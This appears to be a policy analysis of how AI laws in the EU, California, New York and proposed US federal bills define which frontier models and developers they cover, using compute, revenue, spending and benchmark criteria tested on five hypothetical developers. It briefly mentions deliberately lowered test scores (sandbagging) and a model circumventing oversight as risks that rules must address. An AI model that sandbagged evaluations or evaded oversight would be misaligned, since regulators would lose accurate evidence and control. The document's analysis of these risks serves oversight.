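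In the EU, a developer below the threshold for systemic risk must already keep a record of its compute and hand it over on request, unless the open-source exemption relieves it of the record-keeping, but in the three states an official has to open an investigation to learn the same number. A state could close most of this gap by requiring a one-page compute report, and nothing else, from every developer whose compute exceeds a lower figure, such as 10^25. In the worked example, the whole range of estimates is above that figure, so the developer could not plausibly claim that it had nothing to report.

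## Combining and updating criteria, with five test cases

A one-page compute report from every developer above 10^25 operations would work as a filter by helping officials decide which developers to examine. Lawmakers can also combine criteria by requiring a developer to meet all of them or at least one. This choice affects how many dangerous models a law misses and how many harmless ones it covers, even if the criteria stay the same.

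### Three ways to combine criteria

California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet every criterion. They must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million. Under the EU's AI Act, one criterion is enough. A model can enter the regulated class through its capabilities, which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, or through designation. Criteria can also be combined as a filter, where one that is easy to check selects models for examination and a more precise one decides what their developers must do.

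Suppose there are 1,020 models, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute test catches 15 of the dangerous models and 50 of the harmless ones. A capability test catches 16 dangerous models and 40 harmless ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the combinations give these results:

| Rule | Dangerous models covered, of 20 | Harmless models covered, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test alone | 15 | 50 |
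| Capability test alone | 16 | 40 |
| Both tests required | 12 | 2 |
| Either test enough | 19 | 88 |
| Compute as filter, capability decides | 12 | 2 |

A filter imposes full duties for the same models as a rule that requires both tests, but it also imposes some duties for models that meet only the compute test. The compute test catches 65 models. If the law requires both tests, the developers of 14 of these models have full duties and the developers of the other 51 have none. With a filter, the developers of all 65 have to notify the regulator and test their models, so the regulator at least learns about the other 51. Neither arrangement covers a dangerous model that doesn't meet the compute test.

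The mistakes are probably not independent. Learning from a stronger model lets a distilled model score well while staying under a compute threshold. If each test caught every dangerous model that the other missed, a rule that accepted either test would cover all 20 dangerous models, while a rule that required both would cover only 11.

A rule that accepts either criterion also works better when developers keep information secret. If a law requires a model to meet several criteria, the regulator has to prove all of them, and a developer can escape by hiding or avoiding whichever one is easiest. If one criterion is enough, the regulator can use the evidence it has, such as test scores for a model whose compute is secret.

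Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues for filtering models before testing them for dangerous capabilities, because testing every new model would require thousands of evaluations, nearly all of them on harmless models, and would ruin many startups. This argument is convincing for expensive tests, such as trials of whether a model can help an untrained person in a laboratory, but less so for a basket of benchmarks that costs about $6,000 to run. Such a basket could itself serve as a filter alongside compute.

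As an example, the article suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the amount people expected GPT-5 to use. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold based on that expectation could have missed it. Transformer did foresee that reasoning models might be a problem. It proposed counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model, or also covering models with comparable cost or capabilities, and admitted that this was "a bit of a fudge".

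Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with user numbers to catch the most widely used. They would also let a compute threshold trigger precautions immediately, as long as regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. The AI Act does roughly this with its rebuttable presumption, and the Commission can also designate models that the compute threshold misses.

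### Five hypothetical developers

The following cases use invented figures, which stay the same from year to year. None of the developers has affiliates, and all except the last have released their models in the EU and the United States.

| Case | Training compute | Annual revenue | Annual AI research | Test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with a distilled model | 3 × 10^24 | $20 million | $30 million | Level with the weakest leading model |
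| Laboratory without revenue | 2 × 10^26 | None | $600 million | Among the best |
| Very rich firm with a poor model | 2 × 10^26 | $80 billion | $1.5 billion | Far behind |
| Foreign open-weight developer | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Among the best |
| Company with an internal model | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | $6 billion | Ahead of every released model |

The results are for early 2027, when New York's amended law is in force. For the original RAISE Act, the results assume that the legislature never amended it and that 10^26 operations cost $139 million, as in the earlier examples. The spending rule is Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, which covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. The benchmark trigger covers any model that scores at least as high as the weakest model the regulator counts among the most advanced. The results also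 assume that the benchmark scores are accurate.

| Case | EU | California and New York | Original RAISE Act | Spending rule | Benchmark trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with a distilled model | Unclear; in practice only if designated | No duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Laboratory without revenue | Covered | Light duties | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Very rich firm with a poor model | Covered unless it rebuts the presumption | Heavy duties | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
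| Foreign open-weight developer | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Covered |
| Company with an internal model | Probably not covered | Heavy duties | Covered | Covered | Covered only if the company must test it |

**The distilled model.** The EU result is unclear because the text of the Act covers a model this capable, but the Commission takes no action on models below 10^25 operations unless it has designated them. Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers probably would not change this. With a teacher of 500 billion parameters, the firm would have to generate 7 trillion tokens to add the 7 × 10^24 operations needed to reach 10^25.

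The original RAISE Act does not cover the model, whose training compute costs about $4.2 million, just below the distillation clause's $5 million threshold. At $2.40 per chip-hour instead of $2, the cost would reach that threshold, but the firm would still have no duties because it has not spent $100 million on frontier models.

**The laboratory without revenue.** The five rules disagree about this developer because some of them count revenue or spending. Its training run cost about $278 million, enough to meet the original RAISE Act's threshold. But it has no revenue, so it falls below the California and New York revenue thresholds, and it spends $400 million a year, which is too little for the spending rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid version would cover it because a single model above 10^26 operations is enough. In the EU, the developer is unlikely to rebut the presumption of systemic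 risk because its model is among the best.

**The rich firm.** Only the benchmark trigger exempts the firm's weak model from the start. In the EU, the firm must comply while it contests the presumption. Because the model's compute is 20 times the threshold, the firm would need strong test evidence and a good explanation of why the model performs so badly. California and New York offer no such procedure, so their heavier duties apply however badly the model performs.

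**The foreign developer.** The developer published this model's parameters, so anyone can count them. If the model uses 500 billion parameters per token and was trained on 10 to 40 trillion tokens, training took between 3 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a range entirely above the EU threshold. Article 2 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. If a commercial developer offers its model as a free download, that should count as placing it on the EU market, though the developer might dispute this if it had tried to exclude European users.

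In California and New York, an attorney general would have to establish that the compute exceeded 10^26 operations before any duty applied, and then find out the company's revenue to determine which duties applied. The original RAISE Act poses the same difficulty with compute, and its cost threshold falls within the estimated range of $42 million to $167 million. Under the benchmark trigger, the regulator can get a clear answer by downloading the model and testing it. Making a foreign company comply is a separate problem that none of the rules makes much easier.

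**The internal model.** The EU's rules apply when a company places a model on the market, so a company that keeps its best model to itself probably has no duties for it. This is less certain if the company made the model by training a released model further, since the Commission treats a provider's later development as part of the same model. It is also unclear how the rules would apply if the company sold a service that ran on the model.

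California does better here. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the state would know about the model but the public might not.

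The benchmark trigger gives the most sensible results for the four released models, partly because the test cases assume accurate scores. A developer that deliberately lowered its model's scores, or a regulator that used the wrong test harness, could reverse any of these results. The trigger also covers the distilled model only because it scores exactly level with the reference, and one point less on a single test would exempt it.

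A law that applied to any model, released or not, that met either the benchmark trigger or a 10^26 compute threshold would cover all four capable models. It would also cover the rich firm's weak model, but the firm could get that model exempted through an EU-style rebuttal.

### Who may change the criteria

The European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds without new legislation. Article 51(3) lets it amend them by delegated act, and add benchmarks and indicators, when technology changes. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that the article mentions more efficient algorithms and hardware. Article 52(4) gives the Commission a similar power over the seven designation criteria in Annex XIII. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object to a delegated act and can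 extend that period by three more.

The Commission can raise or lower a threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would formally change only the presumption, but in practice it would release most models below the new line unless the Commission designated them. Of the five test cases, the laboratory and the rich firm would remain above the new line. The foreign developer's status would become as unclear in Europe as it is in California.

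An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power in September 2025 to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Department of Technology now assesses the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and sends recommendations to the Legislature, which does not have to follow them.

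The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It isn't clear whether the department has already sent any. Even if they arrive on time and the Legislature agrees, a bill passed in the autumn of 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the law is designed to evolve but warns that there is no guarantee the thresholds will keep up.

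### The dispute over 10^25

In February 2026, the Commission seemed ready to reconsider its compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that set out the Commission's plans for the year. The first priority listed was rules for enforcing the general-purpose model provisions, and the list also included a review of the threshold. The Commission gave low priority to the systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice, but it was unclear from the note whether it had ruled them out for 2026.

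Two months later the Commission had still not promised to change the number, despite the calls for an update. Bertuzzi reported that the threshold dated from 2023 and reflected what models could do then. He saw the dispute as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable. The AI Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still contains the 10^25 threshold. The amendments that entered into force that day gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that they did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

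The main argument for raising the threshold is that it would reduce workload. If tens of additional models cross 10^25 operations, the AI Office has to process their notifications and any rebuttals, and providers of models well behind the leaders have to prepare risk assessments of little value. The argument against raising it is that the presumption is the only part of the system that applies without a decision by the Commission. A higher threshold would shift the burden of proof from the provider to the Commission for many models.

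This makes the Commission's reported priorities look poorly matched. If the Commission raises the compute threshold, it will rely more on designation to catch capable models below the threshold. But the designation criteria, which have no weights and few numbers, are among the items it put off. Clearer criteria would do more to catch small models like the distilled one than any plausible change to the threshold, since even halving it to 5 × 10^24 operations would leave that model below it.

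### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has considered replacing the state laws with a single federal one. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Maldonado reports that it kept the 10^26 compute threshold. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it also added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer, which the state laws define without one. Under that definition, a laboratory with no sales would be exempt from even the lighter duties. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

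The sponsors then divided the package, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, explains. Its safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Saxena describes the bill's obligations as depending on what a system can do. In fact, the text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on compute, revenue and spending. It uses the 10^26 threshold to define a frontier model and adds two higher tiers:

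| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must meet both thresholds to enter a higher tier. Frontier developers must publish reports on their models and report incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual audit and register with the Department of Commerce. Very large ones need continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation.

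The bill fixes some problems with California's revenue test. It recalculates the figures on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing company can change tier mid-year. Its revenue minimum is also low, at about $17 million a year on average. If Anthropic's 2023 revenue was anywhere near $100 million, the company met the revenue half of the test before it released Claude 3 Opus.

The laboratory with no revenue is still exempt from the large tier because both figures are required, even though it spends $1.8 billion over 36 months, almost twice the minimum. The rich firm, with $4.5 billion in AI spending, counts as a large developer despite its poor model, and the company with the internal model counts as a very large developer. The bill does not cover the distilled model at all.

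That exclusion has more serious consequences here than under the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not use this power if the distilled model proved dangerous, because training it took far fewer than 10^26 operations. The bill would also prevent states from adding their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, so a mistake in the federal definition would be harder for states to correct.

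The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would require the Under Secretary to consider an increase at least every two years. Only Congress could lower them. Yet the Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best covers developers who present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms, which are often a reason to lower a compute threshold.

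This restriction can reasonably be defended because lowering a threshold imposes duties on companies that Congress never chose to regulate, while raising one only frees companies from duties. Another federal bill goes further in protecting Congress's role. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The definition could be broadened or narrowed this way, but each change would have to wait for Congress to act.

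The FRONTIER Act's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws, leaving states free to cover models the federal definition missed. It would also add duties for developers whose AI systems help build new models. The report does not indicate whether the thresholds would change.

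### A definition kept by an agency

Maldonado wants Congress to replace the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to write the definition. CAISI would consult the private sector and update the definition regularly.

Sexton's proposal is similar but leaves more room for decisions about individual models. He considers compute a workable proxy for now, but wants a federal law that permits capability-based designations in coordination with CAISI. The EU can already designate models based on capability. He would give the task to the federal government because developers release the same models across state and national borders.

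Either proposal could cover the distilled model, which every compute-based American rule misses. But neither specifies which tests would apply or what score would count as dangerous. CAISI would face all the difficulties of elicitation, leaked questions and sandbagging. It also works with developers voluntarily, as Sexton notes, so it is poorly placed to get evidence about a company that would prefer to avoid regulation. CAISI would need a right to demand access to the internal model and the laboratory's unreleased work.

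Consulting the private sector is also risky because the companies that know most about dangerous capabilities are the ones the definition would regulate. A large developer might favour tests that exempt its own smaller models or cover a rival's. Publishing the tests, the reasons for each threshold and every company's comments would make this influence easier to notice, but would not remove it.

### Adaptability and legal certainty

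A threshold that suits the field at one of the FRONTIER Act's biennial reviews could be badly out of date by the time its replacement applies. Heim and Koessler report that training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that continued, the largest run would grow sixteenfold between two reviews. The bill also requires at least 180 days between publishing a new threshold and applying it, which would bring the growth to about thirty-twofold.

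Frequent changes also cause problems. Suppose a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations under a threshold of 10^26 and doesn't budget for a safety audit. If the regulator lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through the run, the developer has to find auditors and write a framework while training continues. A law could prevent this by applying the threshold in force when training began. But a dangerous model below the old threshold would then go unregulated if its training began a week before the change, so the regulator would also need the power to designate it individually.

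When compute figures are secret, mainly the developer can be certain whether a model meets a compute threshold. Under a capability definition, outsiders can test a released model, but the developer may not know before training whether the finished model will qualify. Forecasts from smaller models would help.

Much of the conflict between adaptability and certainty comes from treating every part of the definition as equally easy or hard to change. The law could fix the kinds of evidence that count, who decides, how developers can object and how much notice they get of changes. An agency could update the numbers, tests and reference models to cover more models or fewer. Developers would know the procedure even if they could not predict the next threshold.

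The notice period doesn't have to be long. New York gave developers about nine months between enacting its new definitions and applying them. Six months, as in the FRONTIER Act, should be enough for a developer that has already trained models on this scale. A small firm that is suddenly covered may need longer for the audit and framework, but it could report its compute and protect its model's parameters within weeks.
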